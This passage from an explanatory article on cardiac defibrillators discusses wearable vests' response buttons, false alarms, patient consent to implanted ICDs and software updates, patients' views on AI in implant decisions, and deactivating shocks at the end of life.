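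ZOLL's manual tells patients always to press the buttons if they hear the siren and are awake. Pressing them signals that the patient is awake, and the device then delays the shock. This is quite different from asking for consent, because the manual does not invite patients to consider whether they want a shock. Zishiri and Chung describe one exception, a man with sustained VT who held off the shock for ten minutes and then allowed it. The shock failed, and drugs later restored his normal rhythm.

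A patient who does not respond to the alarm is also not necessarily unconscious. The patient may be asleep or, as ZOLL warns, riding a motorcycle or using a lawnmower that drowns out the siren. Kestra Medical Technologies' *ASSURE Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator (WCD) System Instructions for Use* (2021) describes two early studies in which the company set off alarms at random while people slept or went about their day. It counted an alarm as missed if the person did not press the button within 20 seconds. For its safety calculations, Kestra assumed that people would miss 23.1% of alarms. This was the upper end of the plausible range, so the true share may well be lower.

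If a relative presses the buttons to spare an unconscious patient a shock, the device registers the patient as awake and withholds the shock, which can be fatal. ZOLL therefore allows only the patient to press them. In the US study, one patient died after a bystander prevented treatment.

### Patients who are awake in VT

Patients in VT are often not about to lose consciousness, although the argument from lack of time assumes they are. Kovacs and colleagues reviewed 111 recordings of VT or VF from the Swiss registry of LifeVest patients. In 89 (80%), the arrhythmia lasted at least 30 seconds and the patient withheld the shock, while 17 ended in a shock.

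A few patients can account for many of these episodes. Zishiri and Chung describe a woman with an inherited rhythm disorder who had 139 episodes over seven years. All but six ended by themselves while she held off the shock, and she was sometimes still awake 60 to 80 seconds after the arrhythmia began. Other patients in the same German study withheld treatment during VTs that lasted up to 20 minutes. Such episodes are much less common when counted by person. *Prevention of Early Sudden Cardiac Death after Myocardial Infarction* reports that 5 of 105 Austrian wearers had a stable VT without a shock, a share similar to that in the VEST trial.

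For patients like the woman with 139 episodes, an immediate shock each time would have been painful and nearly always unnecessary. But a patient who is awake cannot know how the VT will end. In a case ZOLL published, a man developed VT at 204 beats a minute five days after leaving hospital. He was conscious when the alarms began and used the buttons to delay treatment for some time. He then lost consciousness, and the vest delivered a shock that ended the VT. He later received an ICD.

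ZOLL presents this as a success, and in an important respect it was, because the device protected him once he could no longer answer. But the delay didn't help him, since he fainted and needed the shock anyway. He would have been in more danger if he had been driving or if the fall had displaced the electrodes. The buttons let him act on how he felt, but he needed to know whether the VT would stop.

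An ICD may have time to ask the patient before treating some VTs. The delayed programme in the MADIT-RIT trial waited a minute before treating slower VTs, which is longer than the LifeVest's usual alarm. Asking before ATP would gain little, because ATP is usually painless. The case for asking is strongest when ATP has failed and an awake patient with a reasonably stable VT is about to receive a painful shock. A warning would give the patient a chance to sit down or stop the car. If the device waited longer, an ambulance might arrive and a doctor could sedate the patient before shocking the heart.

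There is time to ask the patient, but doing so poses practical difficulties. Some ICDs can already sound a tone or vibrate, but the patient would need a controller within reach day and night to answer. The device would also have to judge when the VT was becoming too dangerous to wait, which is hard because it measures electrical activity, not blood pressure.

### False alarms and inappropriate shocks

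Asking is most useful when the device is wrong. Skin electrodes pick up movement and poor contact, so wearables raise many false alarms. In the Swiss registry, 456 patients wore the device for an average of two months and had 10,653 alarms. Kovacs and colleagues examined the 2,996 recordings that lasted 30 seconds or more and found that 3.7% showed VT or VF and 91% were electrical noise. Nobody in the registry received an inappropriate shock.

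Other hospitals found similar results. Nägele, Groene and colleagues (2022), in *Experience with a Wearable Cardioverter-defibrillator in 436 Patients*, judged only 38 of 3,135 automatic alarms correct and recorded no shocks of any kind. In the Austrian registry, 97.5% of alarms were inappropriate. The buttons probably prevented some shocks, but many false signals would have stopped without them, and the registries don't separate those cases from the shocks the buttons prevented.

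Being asked often is a burden. *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* reports 3,019 false alarms in 78 of 134 Swiss patients, and gives disturbed sleep and anxiety as reasons some people stop wearing the vest. The patients with frequent alarms wore theirs for as many hours a day as the others, but the alarms may still have bothered them.

Kestra designed its ASSURE vest, which has a single response button, to reduce false alarms. In the company's ACE-DETECT study, 130 people who already had an ICD wore the vest for about 30 days. Kestra turned off the shocks and audible alarms, so the vest only recorded when an alarm would have sounded. Barbella (2022) reports one false shock alarm every 1,333 days, compared with the study's target of fewer than one every 3.4 days.

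The improvement looks large, but its exact size is uncertain because the study covered only 3,501 days of wear, and at that rate there would have been fewer than three false alarms in total. The study also cannot show how people respond to alarms, because nobody heard any. In a much larger post-approval study of 21,612 patients, 94% had no false shock alarm, according to the company's announcement, carried in DAIC's *Wearable Defibrillators Study Confirms Effectiveness, Safety of Kestra's ASSURE Device* (2025). On its web page *Primary Results from the ASSURE WCD Clinical Evaluation Post Approval Study (ACE-PAS)*, Kestra compares this result favourably with other wearables but acknowledges that no controlled study has tested them against each other.

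The Jewel is a patch that the patient sticks to the chest and side. A random forest, a type of machine-learning model, classifies every few seconds of signal as needing a shock or not. So machine-learning software can already trigger a shock, at least in a worn device. After its final check of the rhythm, the Jewel waits another 8 seconds to give the patient time to defer the shock.

Zishiri and Chung give the rate of inappropriate shocks in WEARIT/BIROAD, an early trial of the wearable defibrillator. The FDA gives the rates for VEST and the Jewel, and DAIC the rate for the ASSURE vest. The last column converts them to a full year:

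| Study | Inappropriate shocks per 100 months of use | Per 100 years of use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WEARIT/BIROAD, early wearable | 0.67 | 8.0 |
| VEST, LifeVest | 0.37 | 4.5 |
| Jewel approval trial | 0.36 | 4.3 |
| ASSURE post-approval study | 0.65 | 7.8 |

The Jewel's rate is very uncertain, with an upper limit of about 1.5 per 100 months. The ASSURE rate allows a rough check of Kestra's assumption about missed alarms. If a false alarm occurs every 1,333 days and patients miss 23.1% of them, they would receive about 0.53 inappropriate shocks per 100 months. Kestra expected this method to overestimate the risk, but the rate observed in ASSURE was slightly higher. The most likely reason is that the small first study underestimated how often false alarms occur in ordinary use.

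### Why these rates say little about an ICD

The yearly figures for wearables are close to those for ICDs, of which roughly 3 to 7% deliver an inappropriate shock in the first year. But unlike the ICD figures, they leave out the errors that wearers catch in time. Asking still makes a difference, because a wearable has a noisier signal and would probably shock far more people without the buttons that let them stop it.

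The studies also use different measures. Wearable studies report shocks per month of use, and most people use the device for only a few months, so few receive a shock. ICD studies usually report how many people receive at least one shock over a year or more. Wearables cannot pace, so they have no equivalent of inappropriate ATP. The patients differ too, because many wearers have recently had a heart attack or been diagnosed with heart failure.

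An ICD that asked the patient before delivering a shock would probably raise fewer false alarms than a vest, because its lead is inside the body. No one knows how many inappropriate shocks its patients would prevent. Finding out would require testing such a device, because the number cannot be inferred from results for wearables.

### Atrial defibrillators that patients could trigger

Patients have controlled an implanted defibrillator before, but for a less urgent rhythm. In the 1990s, the company InControl developed the Metrix Atrioverter, which shocked the upper chambers of the heart to end atrial fibrillation. This rhythm can cause strokes and heart failure, but the heart keeps pumping. A patient usually has many hours to decide on a shock and can choose to have it at home, at a clinic or after taking a sedative.

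A trial led by the Dutch cardiologist Hein Wellens and published in 1998 tested the Atrioverter in 51 people whose atrial fibrillation had not responded to drugs. Doctors supervised the shocks in the trial. The device restored a normal rhythm in 96% of 227 episodes, but in 27% of episodes the patient needed several shocks because the fibrillation soon returned. Later, patients could start the treatment themselves at home. Medtronic's Jewel AF, which is unrelated to the Jewel patch, combined patient-triggered atrial shocks with the automatic treatment of an ordinary ICD.

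Neither device became a standard treatment, probably mainly because the shocks hurt. An atrial shock needs only a few joules, but most people find anything above about one joule painful, and these patients were fully awake. Choosing when to be shocked removed the surprise but did not reduce the pain, and people with frequent episodes had to make that choice repeatedly. The Atrioverter also could not rescue a patient if a shock set off VF. Catheter ablation, which destroys the tissue that starts the fibrillation, could prevent episodes rather than stop them one at a time.

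Doctors gave patients control of the atrial devices because waiting was fairly safe, which supports the argument that other devices don't ask first because there is too little time. The atrial devices also suggest that patients may not want to use that control often if the treatment hurts.

### Brain implants that warned of seizures

NeuroVista, a US company, developed a brain implant that warned of seizures but delivered no treatment, leaving the response to the patient. Fifteen people in Australia with epilepsy that drugs could not control received it in 2010 and 2011. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and a hand-held unit showed a coloured light for a high, moderate or low risk of a seizure. When the light showed a high risk, the patient could take medication, find a safe place, cancel a trip or ignore the warning.

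Ethicists later interviewed some of the participants. Several felt more confident and more in control of their lives. But the warnings could also be a burden, because each one called for a decision and reminded the person of the illness. One participant felt less in control with the device than without it, and became depressed. The interviews included too few people to establish how common either reaction is, but they show that information and choice can make some patients feel worse.

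The situation differs from VF because a seizure usually ends by itself and the warning came early enough for the person to act. It is closer to what ICD patients would face if their devices forecast arrhythmias. After each warning, true or false, they would have to decide whether to change their plans for the day. Patients don't have to make that decision when an ICD only treats VF.

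## What has the patient consented to?

An ICD patient has usually agreed, before the operation, that the device may pace or shock the heart without further permission. This advance agreement to a kind of treatment, called standing consent, is a good justification for a shock during ventricular fibrillation (VF), and it probably extends to ordinary programming and to updates that correct errors. It is weaker if the patient never understood how the device behaves, and it doesn't cover functions that nobody mentioned or make an unsafe device acceptable.

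### The argument for standing consent

A surgeon who operates on an anaesthetised patient relies on consent that the patient gave earlier. The argument that an ICD does the same, over a much longer period, has four premises:

1. Before the implantation, the patient understood what kind of treatment the device gives.
2. The patient agreed to it freely.
3. The patient can withdraw the agreement later.
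4. The shock, when it comes, is the kind of treatment the patient agreed to.

If all four are true, the shock has the patient's consent even though nobody asks at the time.

Consent to an ICD differs from consent to surgery mainly in the delay that follows. An operation usually takes place within days or weeks of consent, but an ICD may first fire years later, when the patient's health and wishes have changed. In Relias Media's *Are Patients Prepared for Reality of Life With Implantable Devices?*, clinical ethicist Cynthiane Morgenweck gives the example of someone who accepts an ICD to prevent sudden death, but who may later develop Alzheimer's disease and prefer a sudden death to a long decline.

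### Presumed consent and binding promises

Emergency doctors treat an unconscious stranger because most people would want them to. This presumed consent is a guess about what the person wants, and doctors must drop it if they learn that the person has refused. An ICD patient has agreed to the implant, so doctors don't have to guess about that. But if the patient didn't know that the device could shock them, their agreement is hardly better than a guess about whether they would accept the shocks.

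A Ulysses contract is a binding promise that goes further than standing consent, because the person asks others to ignore any later objection. It is named after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast. In *The Heart of the Matter*, Burton, Clayville and colleagues describe advance directives partly as Ulysses contracts, which a patient can use to guard against decisions she might make when she can no longer decide well. Consent to an ICD does not bind the patient in this way. Burton and colleagues treat consent as a process, so patients who can still decide for themselves may change their minds.

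Their fictional patient, Joe, shows how hard this can be. He has an ICD, early dementia and a years-old do-not-resuscitate order. His cardiologist explains that shocks would be very painful and that his heart would probably need several. Joe asks the doctor to switch off the ICD at the next visit, but changes his mind at home. Neither his wife nor his doctor is sure that he understood the explanation.

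If Joe can still make this decision, his latest wish counts and the ICD stays on. If he can't, someone has to weigh the old order against what he says now. The order already conflicts with the active ICD, which would attempt a rescue that the order rules out.

### What patients understand

A patient doesn't need to know how an ICD counts heartbeats. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, cite a legal standard under which doctors must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. For an ICD, that should include:

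- the device acts without asking, possibly while the patient is awake
- it sometimes shocks by mistake
- the patient could choose medication without an ICD
- a clinician can later switch off the shocks

Even with a careful explanation, patients cannot know in advance what a shock will feel like to them. Morgenweck reports descriptions that range from hardly noticeable to a sledgehammer blow to the chest.

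Many patients appear to know less than this standard requires. The Dutch Healthcare Institute, a government body, found that patients often receive too little or incorrect information about the complications of an ICD. Surveys also found that many recipients did not know a clinician could switch off the shocks. Morgenweck recommends raising the subject before implantation and again at routine visits, at battery changes and when a patient learns of a life-limiting illness.

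Decision aids, which set out the options and their risks, have so far made little difference. *The development of a decision aid for shared decision making* (Yilmaz, Egorova and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built a web-based aid for Dutch ICD patients. *The Dutch Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillator Decision Aid in Clinical Practice* reports a trial at six hospitals with 150 patients considering a first ICD or a replacement. Patients rated shared decision-making highly with or without the aid. Their median score for decisional conflict, which measures how uncertain people feel about a choice, was 12.5 with the aid and 16.4 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

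People can feel comfortable with a decision they have misunderstood, so low conflict is not evidence of understanding. In the Dutch trial, patients with more education answered more of the knowledge questions correctly, so the explanations may work less well for patients with less education.

*Facilitating Shared Decision Making among Black Patients* describes an American trial at 14 clinics that randomly assigned 330 Black adults with heart failure, all eligible for an ICD for primary prevention, to a video about ICDs or to usual care. According to 2 Minute Medicine, people who saw the video scored 0.7 points higher on knowledge, but the share who agreed to an ICD was almost the same in both groups. A better-informed patient may reach the same decision, so this result does not necessarily mean the video failed.

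### Whether patients agree freely

*Enhancing patient acceptance of ICD implantation through structured shared decision making* reports that up to 1 in 6 people with a medical reason for an ICD turn it down. Some of those who accept may still not feel free to refuse, especially after a doctor has told them that they might die suddenly. The article's title also combines two aims that may conflict, increasing acceptance and sharing the decision with the patient. If clinics judge conversations by how many patients accept, a conversation that helps a patient make a well-informed decision to refuse will count as a failure.

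The United States makes a formal conversation a condition of payment for some implants. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance for older Americans, introduced the requirement in February 2018 in CMS's *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators*. The patient must meet a doctor, physician assistant, nurse practitioner or clinical nurse specialist, and they must use an evidence-based decision tool about ICDs. The conversation can take place at a separate visit. The current rule, in CMS's *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators (ICDs)*, dates from July 2023, and an update in August 2026 changed only billing codes. It covers these groups:

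| Patient | Formal conversation required? |
| --- | --- |
| Has survived cardiac arrest from VF, or has had sustained VT | No |
| Past heart attack and ejection fraction of 30% or less | Yes |
| Heart failure and ejection fraction of 35% or less, without a previous dangerous arrhythmia | Yes |
| Inherited disorder with a high risk of dangerous arrhythmias | Yes |
| Replacement of an existing ICD | No |

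CMS applies the same coverage criteria to Medtronic's Aurora.

The exemption for survivors is understandable, because the evidence that an ICD prolongs life is strongest for them. But they can also receive a wrong shock while awake, so they need the same information about the device. The exemption for replacements is harder to defend, because by the time the generator is replaced, the patient knows what living with an ICD is like and may be much older or sicker, and the new generator may run different software. A replacement is a natural time to ask whether the patient still wants the treatment.

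The rule also doesn't require anyone to check what the patient understood, and it doesn't cover programming, software or switching off the device. One survey compared 45 patients from before the requirement with 56 from afterwards. Their average knowledge scores were 55.0 and 57.4, not a clear difference, although such a small survey could have missed a modest improvement. In interviews with 20 of these patients, many described seeing several clinicians over multiple visits before deciding. They almost always received the decision aid at the heart-rhythm clinic, and some may have largely made up their minds before they got there.

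### Changing one's mind during an arrhythmia

A patient can withdraw consent by asking a clinician to switch off the device's treatment of fast heart rhythms. This can be done between arrhythmias but usually not during one. Unlike the wearer of a defibrillator vest, a person with an ICD has no button to hold off a shock.

In VF this hardly matters, because an unconscious person cannot form a new wish. But a patient who is awake in ventricular tachycardia (VT) may decide that they don't want the coming shock. For those seconds or minutes, their standing consent in effect binds them, even though they never meant it to. The clinic can reduce the problem by explaining beforehand that patients cannot stop the device at the last moment, so that those who accept an ICD accept this too.

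### Wrong shocks and settings the patient never saw

Consent covers an inappropriate shock, such as one caused by a broken lead, if the patient agreed to be shocked when the device classifies their rhythm as dangerous, but not if they agreed to be shocked only when they are in VF. The first agreement describes more accurately how an ICD works, but a clinic that relies on it has to tell patients that the classification is sometimes wrong. It can also tell them roughly how often this happens.

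A patient who agreed to a small chance of a wrong shock did not also agree to carelessness, such as the clinic ignoring a warning about a damaged lead.

Patients rarely see the settings that determine when the device delivers treatment, although the MADIT-RIT trial showed that these settings greatly affect the risk of inappropriate therapy. A reasonable patient would care about that, but the remedy is for the doctor to choose the better settings, because the patient's consent would not improve poor ones.

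Some choices depend on what the patient values. A roofer may want early treatment because fainting at work could be fatal, whereas someone traumatised by earlier shocks may accept a greater risk of fainting to avoid another shock. The doctor doesn't need to mention intervals or counters, and can simply ask whether the patient fears fainting or shocks more, then choose settings within the range that the evidence supports.

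### A knee implant that could send data

A patient who consents to a device does not automatically consent to everything it can do. Two lawsuits over a knee implant raise this issue, although no court has yet established what happened.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Smart’ implants are driving up health costs* (2026), Steve Russak, a 70-year-old Californian, had a knee replacement in 2025 and woke up to a text message from the implant's manufacturer, Zimmer Biomet. Over the next few days the company sent more messages, asking him to use an app. His new joint was a Persona IQ, which contains a battery, sensors and a transmitter. If the patient authorises it, the implant sends data about walking and range of motion to clinicians and the company.

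Russak says nobody gave him the chance to decline the implant or its data collection. He is suing his doctor, Zimmer Biomet and Canary Medical, which helped develop the device. He has dropped his claims of fraud and breach of fiduciary duty against the doctor, but is still suing on other grounds, including lack of informed consent.

In court documents described in Cybernews' *Man shocked after a doctor secretly placed a smart implant transmitting data*, Russak alleges that a company representative activated his implant in the operating room while he was under general anaesthesia. He also alleges that the companies bypassed Zimmer's enrolment procedure, in which patients create an account, read about the device and agree before they receive it.

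Zimmer and Canary deny every allegation. A Zimmer spokesman declined to discuss the lawsuits but said the implant sends recovery data only after the patient authorises this while setting up an account. Russak has not set up the device to transmit data. His doctor had not responded to the complaint in court when the Los Angeles Times published its report. Another Californian, Jodi Murphy, has filed a similar lawsuit, and her doctor also denies the allegations. Zimmer's lawyers argue in her case that the company does not practise medicine and had no legal duty to obtain her consent.

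Zimmer's point about authorisation answers only part of the complaint. A patient who refuses to send data still has the transmitter in their knee, and Russak says compatibility problems recently prevented him from having an MRI scan. Permission to implant the hardware is separate from permission to use its function, and only permission to implant has to come before the operation.

ICD patients are in a different position because they know they are receiving an electronic device that acts on the heart. An ICD's other functions, such as sending data from home, are a closer parallel. A patient's wish to be rescued from VF is not consent for a company to use their recordings for research.

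### Updates and learned models

A device's software can change after the patient has signed the consent form. In *Five questions every neurosurgeon should ask before implanting an AI-enabled neural device*, Tavallaii, Di Ieva and DeGaetano imagine a patient who is doing well with a brain stimulator that responds to brain signals. The manufacturer has updated the algorithm twice since the operation, so the version now running is not the one on the form. They argue that consent forms should distinguish between the device and its algorithm, because the patient is consenting to both.

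They discuss brain implants, which may adjust stimulation thousands of times, while many ICDs never deliver a shock. But the argument also applies to ICDs, since the software and its settings determine when the device treats. Naming the software version on the consent form would make it possible to check later what had changed. It would not help most patients understand the device, and Spector-Bagdady and London point out that consent forms are already so long that patients rarely read them. A plain sentence about who can change the software, and which changes would require the patient's agreement, would probably be more useful than a version number alone.

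A sensible test is whether the change alters the purpose of the treatment, or its risks, in a way that a reasonable patient would care about. On that test, the original consent covers some changes and not others:

| Change after implantation | Does the original consent cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| A better filter against false signals | Probably, because the treatment is the same and errors become rarer |
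| A longer wait before treating VT | Probably, but the clinic should explain it if the risk of fainting rises |
| A learned model that replaces the rules for detecting VT and VF | Uncertain |
| Treatment on a forecast, before an arrhythmia begins | No, because the patient agreed to treatment of an arrhythmia under way |
| Use of recordings for the company's research | No, because this is not treatment |

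Regulators decide separately whether a manufacturer may release an update at all.

A learned model makes consent harder to judge. Its average error rate can be lower than that of today's ICDs while its results are worse for some patients, such as those with an unusual heartbeat. After a wrong shock, a clinician may also find it harder to identify and correct the cause. Most patients would still want the model if it gave fewer wrong shocks and missed fewer dangerous rhythms. They never approved the individual rules in today's ICDs, so it may not matter to them whether an engineer or a computer chose the numbers.

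Telling patients about an update may be enough if the new model is fixed and has clearly performed better in people like them. New consent seems necessary if the model misses more ventricular fibrillation in exchange for fewer wrong shocks, or if it keeps changing after the update. The experimental detector that Jia, Ping and colleagues described in 2020 would keep changing, because a remote server would retrain it for each patient. Patients would be agreeing to a method of producing future versions, none of which has been tested yet.

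Asking for consent also makes sense only if the patient can refuse. The clinic would have to be able to leave the old software running safely, or offer another acceptable option.

### What patients think about AI in ICD decisions

There is some evidence of what patients would want to know about AI, but it concerns the decision to implant an ICD, not the decision to shock. Researchers in a European project on preventing sudden cardiac death interviewed 24 patients, 15 in the Netherlands and 9 in Germany. Eleven had an ICD, and the other 13 had a heart condition that increased their risk.

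The researchers presented four scenarios in which AI played a growing part in deciding whether a patient should receive an ICD. Most participants had few concerns about AI that helped a doctor estimate risk, which they regarded as part of the doctor's work. They became more worried when AI took an active part in the decision. In the last scenario, the patient dealt with the AI without a doctor, and all 24 participants found this unacceptable.

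Several participants thought AI could compensate for a tired or biased doctor. One woman, whose heart function was not weak enough to make an ICD the obvious choice, thought a recommendation based on data would have made her more confident about accepting the device. But some participants said they would forgive a doctor's mistake more readily than a computer's.

Few wanted a technical explanation. They expected doctors to check that the system was reliable and to discuss what its advice meant for their own lives. They most wanted to see for themselves how it had performed with previous patients. This suggests that a consent form should give a learned detector's error rate before explaining how the detector works.

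The sample was small and fairly uniform, and it may have missed people who are less comfortable with technology, because the researchers recruited through patient organisations, mostly online. The participants' demand for a human decision applies to the earlier choices about whether to implant the device and what software it should run, but it cannot apply directly to a shock during VF, when no doctor has time to decide.

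### Why disclosure cannot replace safety

These patients expected somebody else to make sure that the AI worked, and Spector-Bagdady and London argue that they were right to expect this. Consent matters because it lets people choose according to their own values. It can make an operation permissible when it would otherwise be an assault. But patients cannot judge whether an algorithm is accurate, so their consent cannot replace evidence of its accuracy.

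Spector-Bagdady and London compare two uses of AI. A patient can choose whether to talk to a mental-health chatbot before making a therapy appointment. An automatic warning for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is part of how a hospital works, and patients and clinicians usually can't opt out of it. In both cases, the hospital needs sufficient evidence that the tool is safe, effective and fair before it makes sense to ask which uses require the patient's consent.

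Whether to have an ICD is a personal choice, but its detection software should be accurate before anyone offers the device. If a doctor has good reason to think that a new detector misses VF, a reasonable patient would want to know, and the law may require the doctor to say so. But telling the patient does not make it right to implant the device.

Patients sometimes have good reasons to accept an unproven device, as participants in the first ICD trials did. But even in a trial, consent is one of several conditions for using the device. Trials also have safeguards that ordinary care lacks, including independent review and a plan for stopping if the device does harm.

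It is also hard to say how much evidence is enough without making a value judgement. A detector that prevents many painful shocks but misses one extra case of VF might be acceptable to some patients and not to others. Spector-Bagdady and London accept that patients' preferences should inform such standards but not be their only basis. Patients could help set the acceptable balance of errors while a detector is still in development and can be changed. By the day before surgery, a patient can only accept the result or refuse the device.

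## Who can stop or change the device after it is implanted?

A patient can ask for different settings or to have the shocks turned off, but a clinician has to make the change using a programming device. A magnet over the generator also suspends the shocks, but only while it stays there. Many people therefore die with the shock function still on, and some receive shocks in their last hours. The radio link that clinicians use to change the device creates a security risk, but no attack is known to have harmed a patient.

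### Magnets, programmers and surgery

| Means of control | Who can use it | Effect | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magnet on the chest | Anyone who has one, usually ambulance or ward staff | Suspends pacing and shocks for fast rhythms | While it is in place, with a time limit on some brands |
| Programmer beside the patient | Clinic staff, or a company representative on a doctor's order | Changes settings or switches off treatment | Until someone reprograms the device |
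| Programmer under remote control | A specialist elsewhere, with a helper beside the patient | The same | The same |
| Surgical removal | A specialist in an operating room | Ends every function | Until a new implantation |

A sensor in the generator detects the magnet, and the device stops treating fast rhythms until someone takes the magnet away. It normally continues to pace a slow heart. The magnet is useful in an emergency, for example when a broken lead keeps setting off shocks in a patient who is awake. But ICDs made by Biotronik resume treatment after eight hours, even with the magnet in place. NHS Scotland therefore tells staff to lift the magnet and reapply it every seven hours if the device is a Biotronik or they don't know the brand. West Midlands Palliative Care's *ICD management* gives the same advice with an interval of seven and a half hours. Clinicians can set some models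 to ignore magnets.

Staff use a programmer to make a lasting change. According to Resuscitation Council UK's patient leaflet *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter-defibrillators towards the end of life* (2020), a physiologist or ICD nurse can switch off the shocks in a few minutes, usually in the clinic and occasionally at the patient's home. The device still paces a slow heart and, if it has a lead for that purpose, coordinates the ventricles. Staff can switch the shocks back on in the same way.

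Removing the device requires an operation. Leads that have spent years in a vein can grow into its wall, and pulling them out can tear the vein, so surgeons sometimes leave them behind. Changing the device is simpler when its battery runs down, because the doctor can then fit an ordinary pacemaker or nothing at all. *Cardiac implantable electronic device upgrades and downgrades* (2025), a statement by five heart-rhythm societies, describes such changes as increasingly common.

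Patients can do little by themselves. They can refuse a new generator, or unplug the home monitor, which stops only the flow of data. A magnet, which can block shocks while it is over the device, is the closest thing they have to the response buttons on a wearable defibrillator. A patient who faints while holding the magnet by hand will probably drop it, and the device will resume treatment, but a magnet taped in place will also block a shock that could save their life.

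### Changing an ICD from a distance

Clinicians can already reprogram some implanted monitors over the internet. *Real-world use of insertable cardiac monitor remote programming* covers one such monitor at 23 European centres. A wrong setting on this monitor might lose a recording, but it cannot cause or prevent a shock.

Changing an ICD remotely still seems to require a specialist to operate, from elsewhere, a programmer placed beside the patient. Healio's *Remote ICD deactivation feasible in patients receiving comfort-based end-of-life care* (2023) describes a test at Queen's University in Kingston, Canada. The hospital sent a programmer to each of six dying patients who had asked for deactivation. A helper, such as a relative, positioned it, opened a secure connection and called the heart-rhythm team. A team member then switched off the shocks, antitachycardia pacing (ATP) and alarms,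 and a messenger returned the programmer to secure storage.

The method worked in all six patients, but four of them were in an acute care hospital, where staff could have done the job in person, and only one was at home. *Remote-control Interrogation, Testing, and Reprogramming of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Kloosterman, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) describes a Florida study in which a technician went to patients' homes and set up the programmer. A doctor controlled it remotely while talking to the patient by video.

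Remote control can matter most where nobody nearby knows how to reprogram the device. *Realtime Remote Programming in Patients Carrying Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* describes an 83-year-old man with rectal cancer who had palpitations and occasional shocks for weeks, and then fainted. The small hospital that admitted him had no staff qualified to reprogram his ICD. Specialists elsewhere connected to it and found that it had recorded 64 episodes of ventricular fibrillation, as many as 45 of them within 26 hours.

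### Shocks in the last day of life

The most direct evidence comes from Sweden, where ICDs must be removed after death. In a 2014 paper, Kinch Westerdahl and colleagues analyzed the recordings in 125 of these devices and found that 31% of the patients had received a shock in their last 24 hours, and 35% had had a dangerous ventricular rhythm in their last hour. Gerstenfeld, in *Are Implanted Defibrillator Therapies Deactivated at End of Life?*, adds that 80% died in a hospital or care facility, so staff who could have arranged for deactivation were usually nearby.

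About half of the patients (52%, or about 65 people) had a do-not-resuscitate order. In 65% of those with an order (about 42 people), the ICD was still set to deliver shocks a day before death, and almost a quarter of that group (about 10 people) then received at least one shock. Some of the 42 may have wanted to refuse chest compressions but keep the ICD on, so an active device was not necessarily an oversight.

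The recordings can also show when a device failed to deliver needed treatment, which is otherwise hard to count. Gerstenfeld reports four deaths related to device malfunction, and in three of them the ICD had failed to sense VF properly. Four other patients received inappropriate shocks. These numbers are too small to give reliable rates.

Other studies have found lower rates of shocks near death. *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator in Japanese patients with end‐stage heart failure* reports its own rate and one from the MADIT-II trial, and *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life* reports one from the Netherlands. The Canadian figure comes from the Kingston team's earlier study at its own hospital.

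| Patients | Received a shock |
| --- | --- |
| Sweden, 125 deaths | 31% in the last 24 hours |
| MADIT-II, 83 people whose ICD was still on | 12% in the last 24 hours |
| Japan, end-stage heart failure | 27% in the last month |
| Kingston, Canada | About 20% in the last month |
| Netherlands | 9% in the last month |

The Swedish rate is probably too high for today's patients. Of the Swedish ICDs, 82% were for secondary prevention, meaning the patient had already had a dangerous arrhythmia. Many also probably had the older settings that treat sooner. But the other rates may be too low, because hospitals elsewhere rarely read an ICD after death, and a shock at home may never reach the medical record.

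### How often clinicians switch off the shocks

In the largest recent study, from Leiden in the Netherlands, al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues reviewed the records of 1,606 people with an ICD who died between 2006 and 2022 (*Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life*, 2026). Clinicians had switched off the device's treatment of fast heart rhythms in 42% of them. The rate rose from 7% in 2006 to 59% in 2022, but changed little after 2015.

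The 42% figure makes practice look worse than it was, because it includes sudden deaths, which nobody can plan for. Without the 162 sudden deaths and the 157 of unknown cause, the share is 641 of 1,287, or about half. Timing is a bigger concern, because a third of the deactivations took place on the last day of life and only 26% more than a month before death. The researchers had no data on shocks in the final days, so they could not show how many shocks earlier deactivation would have prevented.

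Clinicians deactivated the ICD in 59% of people who died of cancer but only 45% of those who died of heart failure. Heart failure often worsens and then improves, which makes it hard to tell when a patient has entered the last phase. 173 patients (11%) received a replacement device in their last year of life, and each replacement was a chance to discuss deactivation.

Guidelines have recommended discussing deactivation with patients since at least 2010, when the joint European and American statement, *EHRA Expert Consensus Statement on the management of cardiovascular implantable electronic devices*, was published. The 2017 US guideline gives its strongest class of recommendation to telling patients about deactivation, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher. The British Heart Rhythm Society's guideline, *The discontinuation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator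 shock therapies*, is for all professionals who care for patients with ICDs, because the team looking after a dying person often knows little about the devices. Resuscitation Council UK (2020) recommends planned deactivation by a physiologist for most patients, with magnets for emergencies.

Many patients never discuss deactivating the device. In the Dutch study with the 9% shock rate, only 35% of those who died had discussed it. Al Jaff and colleagues cite a European survey in which only 25% of patients knew at implantation that deactivation was possible. Patients in that survey thought the best time to raise it was when their health clearly worsened, and the second-best was before the operation.

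### Is switching off different from never starting?

A patient may refuse an ICD before the operation. If stopping a treatment is morally the same as not starting it, the patient may also have the shocks switched off later. In a 1987 report, the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, defended the view that the two are morally the same. According to The Hospitalist, the center accepted that stopping can feel different to staff but found no morally important difference. Another reason to treat them alike is practical, since people would be more reluctant to try an ICD if they could never have the shocks switched off.

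One objection is that an implant differs from a bedside ventilator. Lantos, in *Reason, Emotion, and Implanted Devices*, cites research in which patients, too, saw deactivating an ICD or pacemaker as morally different from stopping a ventilator or dialysis. Some cardiologists suggest that doctors hesitate to deactivate a device because it has come to seem part of the patient. But if an ICD is part of the patient's body, that seems to strengthen the patient's claim to decide about it. *Turn the Beat Around* (Noah, 2013) examines the legal question of whether the American constitutional right to have external life support removed extends to implanted heart devices.

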